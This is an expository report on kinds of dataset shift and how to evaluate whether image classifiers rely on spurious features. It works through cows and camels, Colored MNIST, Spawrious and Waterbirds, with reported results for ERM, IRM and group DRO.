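# Types of dataset shift and the evaluation of reliance on spurious features

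## What dataset shift is, and what it means to rely on a spurious feature

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model trains on and the data it later handles. A classifier learns from examples, each of which pairs an input (a photograph, say) with a label (the name of the animal in it). Textbook methods assume that later examples will come from the same source in the same proportions, but in practice they often do not. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed.

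Some models fail under such a change because they learned the wrong thing. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, retells an anecdote about a team that trained a model to tell forest photographs with tanks from those without. The model did well on photographs the team had held back from training, but no better than chance in the field. All the tank photographs came from a cloudy day and all the others from clear days, and the model had learned to distinguish them by brightness.

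Whether or not the anecdote is true, it illustrates every part of the problem. Brightness is a spurious feature here, a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. The tank is the core feature, which does define the label. A decision rule that uses a spurious feature is called a shortcut. The held-out photographs could not expose the shortcut because the weather in them matched the labels just as it had in training.

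Testing a model on data that differ from the training data can reveal reliance on a spurious feature, depending on how the data differ. Some shifts leave the link between the spurious feature and the label unchanged, so a model can pass the test while still relying on that feature.

The names for these kinds of shift are fairly recent. Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined "covariate shift" in 2000, and the 2009 volume was the first to use "dataset shift". Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found so many conflicting names in use that they proposed formal definitions for the whole field in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

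### Two ways to split a joint distribution

Dataset shift occurs whenever the training and test data have different joint distributions of the input X and the label Y. A joint distribution gives the probability of each pairing of input and label, and is written P(X,Y) for the training data and Q(X,Y) for the test data. Test data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and test data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

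The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first line, P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how probable each label is given the input. In the second, P(Y) is the share of each class, and P(X|Y) is how often each input occurs within a class. Both lines are always true, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the first when the input causes the label and the second when the label causes the input. In credit card fraud, for example, a user's behaviour determines whether the label is "fraud", whereas in medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms. The direction is debatable for photographs of animals, because the animal causes the picture but an annotator chooses the label by looking at the picture. The definitions below depend only on the probabilities, not on the direction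 of cause.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same.
- Conditional feature shift: P(X|Y) changes.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes.
- Semantic shift: the test data contain classes that were absent from training.

Covariate shift occurs when a camera's training pictures were taken by day and it is now used at night. Label shift occurs when a clinic sees more cases of a disease during an epidemic but the symptoms stay the same. An example of concept shift is a newsletter that readers used to report as spam and now want to receive, so the same text has a different correct label. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines a strict version of semantic shift in which the training and test classes do not overlap, so P(Y) was zero in training for every class in the test set.

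Covariate shift and label shift each hold one factor fixed because if nothing connects the two distributions, nothing learned from P is useful on Q. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also list the cases in which both factors of a split change at once, but say they currently consider these cases impossible to solve.

An input X can be divided into a core feature C and a spurious feature S. Piratla similarly distinguishes features whose relation to the label is stable from features whose correlation with it is incidental. For spurious features, the most important form of conditional feature shift is a change in P(S|Y) while P(C|Y) stays the same. Examples of each class still have the same core feature, but the spurious feature accompanies it more or less often than before.

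Such a change can happen even when the proportions of the classes stay the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example with a disease and two age groups of equal size. In the training population, 40% of people over 40 and 20% of younger people have the disease. In the target population, the figures are 50% and 10%. The overall rate is 30% in both populations, so there is no label shift. Yet people over 40 make up two thirds of the patients in the training population and five sixths in the target population. Age is not a spurious feature in the way that the weather behind a tank is, since it may well have something to do with falling ill, but the arithmetic is the same. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk stress that methods that look for a change in the class proportions will not detect this one.

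### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 450 stand on grass and 50 on sand. Of the camels, 450 stand on sand and 50 on grass. The shape of the animal is C and the background is S. A model that uses only the background, and outputs "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, classifies 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly (90%). It will also score about 90% on new photographs from the same distribution.

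Ordinary training does little to prevent this. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), selects the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples, and that average doesn't depend on whether a correct answer came from C or from S. In the example, only 100 photographs in 1,000 contradict the background rule. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with ERM as often relying on S in this way.

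Those 100 photographs make up two groups, where a group is the set of examples that share one label and one spurious feature. The model correctly classifies every cow on grass and camel on sand, but misclassifies every cow on sand and camel on grass. Its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where it does worst) is therefore zero, even though its average accuracy is 90%.

The table shows this model's scores on five new test sets. For comparison, it also shows the scores of an idealised model that uses only the animal's shape and classifies every sharp photograph correctly.

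| Test set | Kind of shift | Background-only model | Shape-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations reversed: 90% of cows on sand, 90% of camels on grass | Conditional feature | 10% | 100% |
| 800 cows and 200 camels, backgrounds as in training | Label | 90% | 100% |
| The same 1,000 photographs, blurred, background still readable | Covariate | 90% | Depends on the blur |
| 500 cows and 500 camels, all on snow | Covariate | About 50% | 100% |
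| Zebras on grass | Semantic | No correct answer; outputs "cow" | No correct answer; outputs "cow" or "camel" |

The scores in the first two rows follow from one formula. A model that goes by background is right exactly when an animal stands where its kind usually stands, so its accuracy is

Q(cow) Q(grass|cow) + Q(camel) Q(sand|camel).

Reversing the associations sets both conditional probabilities to 0.1, so the accuracy is 10% whatever the mix of animals. If the associations are unchanged but there are 800 cows and 200 camels, both conditional probabilities are still 0.9. The accuracy is again 90% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9), because the label shift changes only the weights on two equal numbers.

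In the 800/200 set, each background's reliability as a sign of the animal changes, even though the model's overall accuracy does not. Grass now has 720 cows and 20 camels, so it indicates a cow 97% of the time, up from 90%. Sand has 180 camels and 80 cows, so it indicates a camel only 69% of the time. Overall accuracy stays the same because the model's extra errors on sand equal the errors it avoids on grass. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that the appearance of each class can stay the same while the probability of a label given the input changes.

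This exact balance depends on the numbers chosen. If 95% of the cows and 85% of the camels had stood on their usual backgrounds, the model would still have scored 90% in training, but it would score 93% on 800 cows and 200 camels and 87% on 200 cows and 800 camels. Label shift can therefore raise or lower the score of a model that relies on a shortcut. It can also reduce accuracy when there is no shortcut. Moreno-Torres and colleagues take two classes that overlap along a single measurement and change their proportions from 50/50 to 80/20. The best dividing line moves towards the rarer class because a borderline case is now more likely to belong to the more common one, so a model that keeps the old line does worse than it could.

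By the definitions above, the 800/200 set is a covariate shift as well as a label shift. Shape determines the label in every photograph, so P(Y|X) is the same as in training, while P(X) has changed because cow pictures are now more frequent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring that a covariate shift also change P(X|Y). *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) goes further and states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. The name given to a shift therefore depends partly on what one is willing to assume. The reversed set is also a covariate shift, as long as shape determines the label, so for studying the shortcut it is more useful to check how P(S|Y) in a test set differs from training.

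The blurred set and the snow set are both covariate shifts, because neither kind of picture occurred in training but a cow is still a cow when it is blurred or standing in snow. In the blurred set, the grass and sand are still recognizable and still appear with the same animals, so the model keeps its 90% accuracy. The snow set has neither grass nor sand, which leaves the model with nothing to base its predictions on. Its accuracy is then about 50% whether it guesses at random or outputs "cow" for every picture, since half the animals are cows.

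Covariate shift does not change P(Y|X), so, as Amos Storkey notes in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, it is not an issue for a model that has the true conditional relation between input and label. The background-only model did worse because it had learned a different rule, which agreed with the true relation on 90% of the training photographs but did not cover snow. Piratla explains such failures in much the same way, saying that the stable relation may hold only for some of the features, while a model that learns from limited and probably biased data comes to depend on others.

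A model that can only output "cow" or "camel" will misclassify every zebra, whichever feature it uses. The background-only model outputs "cow" for a zebra on grass, which suggests reliance on the background, but the shape-only model might also output "cow" because a zebra has no hump. An error rate of 100% therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on S. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a model should not make a prediction on such inputs, which calls for a measure other than accuracy.

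### Names that vary from one literature to another

Research papers don't always use these terms as defined here, and definitions of "covariate shift" vary a good deal. The passage that Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote from Shimodaira mentions only that the distribution of the inputs differs between the observed data and the data used for evaluation. Later definitions spell out the condition that P(Y|X) stays the same, and that is now the common usage. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who called the state of the terminology a "disservice to the field", also found one paper that used the term for a change in P(Y|X) and another that gave two definitions that were not equivalent.

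Label shift has several names, but its meaning is more consistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it "prior probability shift", and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* lists "target shift" and "global drift" as other synonyms.

Conditional feature shift is harder to look up because it appears under other names. For problems like diagnosis, in which the label causes the features, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift as a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed. This report calls that conditional feature shift and uses "concept shift" only for a change in P(Y|X). A closer match comes from research on fairness. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses "dependence shift" for a change in the relation between the label and a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. In one of the two forms it describes, the distribution of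 the attribute within each class changes while the class proportions stay the same. With S as the sensitive attribute, this is the change in P(S|Y) between the training set and the reversed set.

The worst tangle surrounds "semantic shift". In work on out-of-distribution detection, where the aim is to recognise inputs that a model should not try to classify, it means new classes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as the appearance of classes that a model did not see in training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as two independent axes, with new categories on the one and changes to everything except the category on the other. (On that scheme the reversed cows and camels would count as a covariate shift.)

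The fairness survey, however, gives "semantic shift" as another name for label shift. It cites a chapter in a handbook of semantics, an odd source for a machine learning term, and the same entry also discusses samples from unknown classes. Other papers' usage falls somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift" even though their main concern is new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "semantic shifts" as a single heading for label shift and concept shift, and illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class. Tamang and colleagues merge semantic shift with concept shift and define the result as a change in P(Y|X), though their example is a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats.

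The meanings are easy to confuse because adding a new class also changes P(Y), since that class's share rises from zero. The 800/200 set and the zebras both change P(Y), but they are very different tests because the model is able to give the correct answer for every photograph in the 800/200 set and for none of the zebras. From here on, "semantic shift" means only new classes, as in the detection literature, and "label shift" means new proportions of classes that were already in the training data.

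### Reliance and the harm that it does

A model f relies on a spurious feature S if changing S while holding the core feature C fixed can change the model's output. Formally, f(c, s) ≠ f(c, s′) for some value c of C and some values s and s′ of S. For example, the background-only model labels a cow on grass "cow" and the same cow on sand "camel". Researchers can sometimes make this comparison directly by editing the input. The definition does not refer to a test distribution, so reliance is a property of the model.

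Harm is the accuracy a model loses on a particular test set by relying on the spurious feature, so it depends on both the model and the data. The background-only model is the same in every row of the table and always relies completely on the background, but its accuracy on cows and camels ranges from 10% to 90%. A farmer whose cows are always on grass could use it for years without noticing a problem.

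Most studies measure accuracy on shifted data. That is a measurement of harm, and they infer the reliance from it. A slightly more realistic model shows when the inference works. Suppose that a model judges by shape, always correctly, on most photographs and falls back on the background for the remaining share r, and that r is the same in every group. Let a be the share of animals on their usual background. Then the model's accuracy is

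(1 − r) + ra,

and if the share of animals on their usual background goes from a in training to a′ in the test set, the accuracy falls by

r(a − a′).

The fall in accuracy is the amount of reliance multiplied by the change in the association. With r = 0.2, the model scores 98% on the training distribution, where a is 0.9, and 82% on the reversed set, where a′ is 0.1, a difference of 16 points, or 0.2 × 0.8. An evaluator who knows how much the association has changed can divide the fall by that change to recover r. But if the association has not changed, as in the 800/200 set, the fall is zero for every value of r. Adding more photographs would not help this comparison distinguish a model that uses only the background from one that ignores it.

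Blurring can hide the difference or, worse, reverse the ranking of the models. Suppose a heavy blur reduces the shape-only model's accuracy from 100% to 80% but leaves grass and sand as easy to recognize as before. The model with r = 0.2 then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 82%, and the background-only model stays at 90%. Ranking the three by accuracy on the blurred photographs, or by how little accuracy they lost, would put the model that relies entirely on the background first.

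A model can lose accuracy without relying on a spurious feature, because it can be poor at recognising the core feature in a form it has rarely seen. Piratla cites speech recognisers whose word error rate is 4% for American-accented English and between 11% and 55% for Indian-accented English, and an object detector whose average precision on a sofa ranges from 0.1 to 1 depending on the camera angle. He attributes both failures to training data biased towards certain accents and angles. Spurious features may also contribute to these failures, but the figures can be explained without them.

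The size of a drop in accuracy can help separate the two explanations. On a test set with equal numbers of cows and camels, a model that cannot detect the animal and has nothing else to use scores about 50%. Glare or blur can lower accuracy that far, so a score of 50% on the snow set fits both a model that relied on the background and one that relied on shape but could not detect it through the glare. Glare or blur will not ordinarily lower the score much further. To be wrong nine times out of ten, a model needs a feature that consistently points to the wrong answer, as the background does in the reversed set.

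## Coloured digits: reversing the link between a feature and the label

Colored MNIST is a well-known test set of this reversed kind. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) took MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and coloured every image red or green. A model has to predict a label of 0 or 1. The shape of the digit is the core feature C, and its colour is the spurious feature S.

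Arjovsky and colleagues labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and images of 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of these labels at random. They then coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colours for a fixed share of the images in each set. As a result, colour agrees with the final label in 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in the other and only 10% in the test set. Shape agrees with it in 75% of the images in all three sets.

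Colour therefore predicts the label better during training, so a method that only minimises training error will tend to rely on it. The table gives the average accuracy of small neural networks over ten runs.

| Model | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |

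The ERM network's test accuracy of 17.1% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network relied heavily, though not entirely, on colour. If r is again the share of images on which a model relies on the spurious feature, its test accuracy here is 0.75(1 − r) + 0.1r, and 17.1% corresponds to an r of about 0.89. The network's training accuracy was 87.4%, but no rule can average more than 85% on fresh images from the two training sets, so the network had probably also memorised some of its training images.

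Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset to demonstrate invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM keeps the training sets separate and looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every set. Colour doesn't meet this condition, because red indicates a label of 1 with 80% reliability in one set and 90% in the other. Shape meets it because its reliability is 75% in both sets. In practice, they add a penalty to the training loss that grows when rescaling the model's output would lower the loss in any one set. By the same formula as before, the IRM network's accuracy of 66.9% corresponds to an r of about 0.12.

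Later work suggests that these results depend on how a method's settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The usual rule is to keep the version that scores best on held-out data from the training sets. On Colored MNIST this rule favours models that rely on colour, because following colour scores 85% on such data and following shape scores 75%. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) found in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* that ERM and IRM both scored 10.0% on the reversed set when settings were chosen this way. With settings chosen on held-out data from the reversed set itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call oracle selection, ERM scored 26.5% and IRM 51.0%.

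Some experiments fall between these two procedures. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) reports a version in which colour agrees with the label in 95% of one group of training images, 70% of another, and 10% of the test images. The experiment uses a validation set with 20% agreement to choose settings. The link between colour and label is already reversed in that set, so information about the reversal influences the choice of model before the test.

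### How far the link must weaken

The test set almost completely reverses the link between colour and label. A milder change might not have revealed that the ERM network relies on colour, and the dataset's construction is simple enough to calculate how large a change is needed.

When the two training sets are pooled in equal parts, colour matches the label in 85% of images and shape in 75%. Given the label, the errors in the two features are independent, so shape and colour indicate different labels in about 650 of 2,000 pooled images. The label agrees with colour in about 425 of those and with shape in about 225. The best predictor for the pooled data therefore always outputs the label that colour indicates, since shape indicates the same label in the remaining images.

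If colour agrees with the label in a fraction q of the test images, the colour rule's accuracy is q. The shape rule's accuracy is still 0.75, so the colour rule is less accurate only if q is below 0.75.

| q | Colour rule | Shape rule | Colour rule's fall from 85% | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 75% | 5 points | Colour |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 35 points | Shape |
| 0.1 | 10% | 75% | 75 points | Shape |

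At q = 0.8 colour is more weakly associated with the label, but anyone who picks the model with the highest accuracy on this test set will still pick the one that does not use the digit.

The fall in accuracy is more informative here than the ranking. The colour rule loses 5 points and the shape rule loses none, which matches the formula r(a − a′) for r = 1, a = 0.85 and a′ = 0.8. But a fall of 5 points is easy to explain in other ways. For example, slightly untidier handwriting in the test set could reduce a shape model's accuracy by as much. And if q were 0.95, the colour rule would gain 10 points, which few people would see as a warning sign.

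The claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) that any model using spurious features "will fail under distribution shift" is therefore too strong. The theorem Fokoué cites in support is about the worst environment in a collection. The claim is reasonable for that case, since a collection that includes q = 0.1 contains an environment in which the colour rule fails badly. But a particular test set is only one environment, and it may be far from the worst.

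A model can also score high on the reversed set without using shape. The best rule for that set is to output the opposite of what the colour indicates, which is right 90% of the time and beats the best shape rule by 15 points. Nothing in the two original training sets would lead a model to this rule, but training or tuning on reversed data might well produce something close to it.

### Several names for the same recolouring

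The move from the training sets to the test set is a conditional feature shift, in which only P(S|Y) changes.

It is a concept shift too. Consider a green 7, whose shape indicates a label of 1 and whose colour indicates 0. If the two labels are equally common and colour agrees with the label in a share c of the images, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y=1 | shape 1, colour 0) = 0.75(1 − c) / [0.75(1 − c) + 0.25c].

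In the pooled training data, c is 0.85 and the probability that the label is 1 is 0.1125/0.325, or about 0.35. In the test data, c is 0.1 and that probability is 0.675/0.7, or about 0.96. The best guess for the same image therefore changes from 0 to 1. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who collected seven image datasets in a testbed called DomainBed, identify Colored MNIST as the only one in which the true relation between image and label changes from one set to another.

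P(X) changes as well, because green 7s and other conflicting images rise from about a third of the data to 70%. Both factors of the joint distribution P(X) P(Y|X) have therefore changed, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside such cases as impossible to solve. In the alternative factorisation, P(Y) P(X|Y), only P(X|Y) has changed, and only in the part that concerns colour. The problem is solvable because the relation between shape and label is the same in every set.

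If Arjovsky and colleagues had left out the label noise, the probability for a green 7 would be 1 both in training and at test, and the recolouring would count as a covariate shift, like the reversal of the cows and camels. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a dataset of this type. The procedure assigns each image a colour by coin toss, then keeps or discards the image with a probability that depends on whether the colour matches the label. Selection alone creates the association between colour and label, and P(Y|X) is the same in every set as long as the digit determines the label.

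The concept shift arises because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the colours after flipping the labels, so the colour of an image carries information about whether its label was flipped. If they had matched the colours to the provisional labels instead, the labels would still have been noisy, but a 7 would have had the label 1 with probability 0.75 regardless of its colour, and the recolouring would again have been a covariate shift.

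Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) name this difference in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Invariant features, such as the shape of a digit, have the same relation to the label in all environments. They are fully informative if the rest of the input adds no further information about the label, and partially informative if it does. Shape is partially informative in the original Colored MNIST and fully informative in the covariate-shift version. Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets are of the fully informative kind, because an annotator looks at the digit and ignores its colour. They allow an exception for objects so blurred that annotators use the background to help them decide.

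The distinction affects which remedies work. IRM improved on ERM by about 50 points on the original dataset, but Ahuja and colleagues report that it did no better than ERM on the covariate-shift version. The distinction also affects the threshold, which was 0.75 because that was the accuracy of the shape rule. Without label noise that accuracy is 100%, so a model that uses only colour does worse than a perfect shape model for any q below 1.

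### Shortcuts that the training data do not require

In the original Colored MNIST, following colour is the best available solution to the training problem. If the core feature determined the label, the best solution would be to use that feature alone, so the shortcut might disappear. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue that supports this idea. Two fictional students conclude that P(Y|X) is often stable when the labels come from human annotators, which gives ERM a good chance of success, though they add that a shortage of data could still cause trouble.

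Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show that ERM can learn the shortcut anyway. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has 300 coordinates. One coordinate is exactly y, so a model that uses only this coordinate is always right. Another coordinate is the shortcut, which equals 10y in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples, and −10y in the rest. The other 298 are random noise. Because one coordinate determines the label in both distributions, the shift between them is a covariate shift.

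Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with the standard loss. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test data. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy was no better than chance.

This happens because of how the standard method chooses between rules that all fit the training data. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the true label, so a correct answer has a positive margin, which grows with the size of the output. On data that a linear rule can classify perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the rule that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. This favours the shortcut because of its larger scale, since a weight of 0.1 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the coordinate that equals y.

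That leaves about 100 training examples where the shortcut has the wrong sign. The model gets these right by memorising them, using small weights on the noise coordinates that happen to fit them. New examples have different noise, so these weights don't help on the test data. The model was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it disagreed. The shortcut disagreed with the label in nine tenths of the test examples, so overall accuracy was roughly 36%.

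Earlier work often attributed shortcuts to models having more adjustable weights than training examples, but this model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples. Puli and colleagues also prove that the learned rule depends more on the shortcut than on the coordinate that determines the label if the exceptions are few enough and both the scale of the shortcut and the number of noise coordinates are large enough.

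The result depends heavily on the factor of 10, which Puli and colleagues chose themselves. They justify it with experiments in which networks learned the shortcut first. Something similar is plausible for the digits, since *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* describes colour as much easier to learn than shape. The remedy that Puli and colleagues tested also supports their explanation. They designed loss functions that push all the margins towards the same value, which a model can achieve on their data only by using the coordinate that equals y. When they trained a neural network on a version of the task, these losses gave 100% test accuracy, while the standard loss gave less than 50%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, the new losses raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between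 79.4% and 82.8%.

An evaluator therefore cannot rule out a shortcut by showing that the core feature is sufficient for the task, or that P(Y|X) is the same in training and testing. In this example, as in Colored MNIST, reversing its link with the label exposed the shortcut.

### Training on a reversed set

If colour and label are associated in opposite directions in different training sets, a model should rely less on colour. Salaudeen and Koyejo tested this by adding a third training set to the usual two. Colour agreed with the label in 70% of the added images in one experiment and in only 20% in another, so the association was reversed in that set. They used the same test set as before, with 10% agreement, and oracle selection throughout.

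By the threshold argument, when the sets are of equal size, the best rule for the pooled data follows colour if the average agreement between colour and label is above 75%, and shape if it is between 25% and 75%.

| Colour–label agreement in the training sets | Average | Best pooled rule | That rule's test accuracy | ERM's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | Colour | 10% | 26.5% |
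| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | Colour | 10% | 16.3% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | Shape | 75% | 52.6% |

Adding the set with 70% agreement did not help. Adding the reversed set roughly doubled ERM's accuracy, as the argument predicts, but left it more than 20 points below what the shape rule would score. One likely reason is that the threshold assumes a model that reads every digit perfectly. At an average agreement of 63%, colour still carries some information, and a network that is unsure whether a digit is a 4 or a 9 will do better on the training data if it uses colour to decide. Puli and colleagues' work suggests another reason, which is that ERM can rely on an easy feature even when the data don't favour doing so.

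When the average agreement between colour and label is close to 50%, colour is almost no help in predicting the label during training. Salaudeen and Koyejo's main experiment includes such a case, because they used each of the three original sets in turn as the test set. When they tested on the 90% set, they trained on the 80% and 10% sets, which average 45%. With ordinary selection, ERM then scored 71.8%, close to the maximum of 75% achievable from shape alone.

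Group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight to whichever training set currently has the highest loss, made better use of the reversed data. The colour rule's accuracy on its worst training set is 80%, 70% and 20% in the three rows of the table, while the shape rule scores 75% on every set. The method's test accuracy in those rows was 26.0%, 36.4% and 71.4%, so it came near the ceiling only in the third row, where following colour would have given 20% accuracy on one of the training sets.

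These results make any score on a reversed test set harder to interpret. A model that scores 71% after training only on data where colour agrees with the label has avoided the shortcut without being shown that it would fail, whereas one that gets the same score after training on a reversed set has had that information. Salaudeen and Koyejo similarly suggest that ERM may do well on many benchmarks because the test data resemble a mixture of the training data.

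### Knowing which feature to reverse

Colored MNIST gives clear results because its designers added the spurious feature themselves. They know what S is, can read its value from every image, and can set the strength of its association with the label. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, the designers of such a dataset know in advance which features will generalise, so a method that uses this knowledge has an unfair advantage. For example, converting every image to grey would solve the problem, as the third row of the first table shows.

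The designer of the dataset even chooses which feature is the core one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of the dataset in which the colour has a stable relation to the label and the digit does not. One of the failures of the practical form of IRM is clearest in those versions.

Researchers can keep this control and still use more realistic pictures. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call Colored MNIST over-simplistic. For *Spawrious*, they used an image generator to make about 152,000 photo-realistic pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the easiest of their tests, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another appear in the desert, and the same percentages of labradors appear on dirt. At test, every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador is in the desert. The other two breeds swap backgrounds in a similar way,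 so a model that relied only on background would score zero.

A medium-sized network that Lynch and colleagues trained with ERM scored 72% on this test and 66% on a harder one built on the same principle. Guessing would score 25%, so the network must have relied largely on the dogs. The backgrounds caused at most 28 points of error on the first test and 34 on the second, and perhaps fewer, because some of the errors may come from breeds that are hard to tell apart on any background.

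Lynch and colleagues could arrange that swap because they wrote the prompts for the image generator and knew the background of every picture. An evaluator using photographs or medical scans collected by someone else may not know which features are spurious or which images contain them. Puli and colleagues describe finding these features as laborious manual work, and nobody can build a reversed test set without doing it.

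## Birds on land and water: testing each group separately

If the spurious feature is labelled in every test image, an evaluator can find a shortcut by scoring each group separately, without reversing the correlation between that feature and the class. The best-known dataset for this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds that show either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a forest). A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds.

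In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the group sizes:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable score.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. They weighted each group in the average by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

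The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was larger on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The ERM network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group.

On the Waterbirds training images, the same kind of network had 100% accuracy in every group, so it had probably memorised the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average test accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which here weights the four groups instead of whole training sets, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% after one pass.

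These results are old, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds. Lynch and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks as over-saturated, citing group DRO's score of about 90%. But researchers still use both datasets, as in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026).

### Why the mix of groups does not change their scores

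Let A(y, s) be a model's accuracy on test images with label y and spurious feature s. Its accuracy on the whole test set is the sum over all groups of

Q(y) Q(s|y) A(y, s).

Label shift changes Q(y), and a change in the link between the feature and the label changes Q(s|y). Neither changes the accuracy A(y, s), because it is measured only on images with label y and feature s. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest A(y, s), so it also stays the same.

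Suppose a model correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The table shows its scores on four test sets. The first three have the same share of each kind of bird as the training data.

| Test set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds as in training | 96.9% | 60% |
| Half of each kind of bird on each background | 86.7% | 60% |
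| 95% of each kind of bird on the wrong background | 76.5% | 60% |
| 80% waterbirds, backgrounds as in training | 94.2% | 60% |

Changing the mixture of groups can move the same model's average by 20 points, so averages from papers that weight the groups differently are not comparable. No mixture could bring the average below 60%, because a weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest component. Sagawa and colleagues justify their training method with the corresponding fact about loss, that the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures equals the loss on the worst group.

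The argument requires that the images within each group stay the same. Blurring the photographs would change the group accuracies. The groups must also be defined by label and feature together. In the example, accuracy on all birds on land is 98.4% with the training mix and 89.9% with balanced backgrounds, because waterbirds make up a larger share of the birds on land in the second set. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for audits that compare chest X-ray models across demographic groups. An apparent gap may arise because the groups have different mixes of diagnoses, so the study samples the same mix for each group.

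Changing the mix in the training data produces a different model, so accuracy within each group can change. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), ERM's worst-group accuracy was 64.9% when 95% of the training birds had matching backgrounds and 46.4% when all of them did.

The mix of groups in the test data still affects how precisely researchers can measure each group's accuracy. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is about 6.5 points with 56 images and 2 points with 600. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also tends to underestimate the true minimum. Small groups cause similar problems when researchers choose between versions of a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results from several correction methods to validation sets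 with only two images per minority group.

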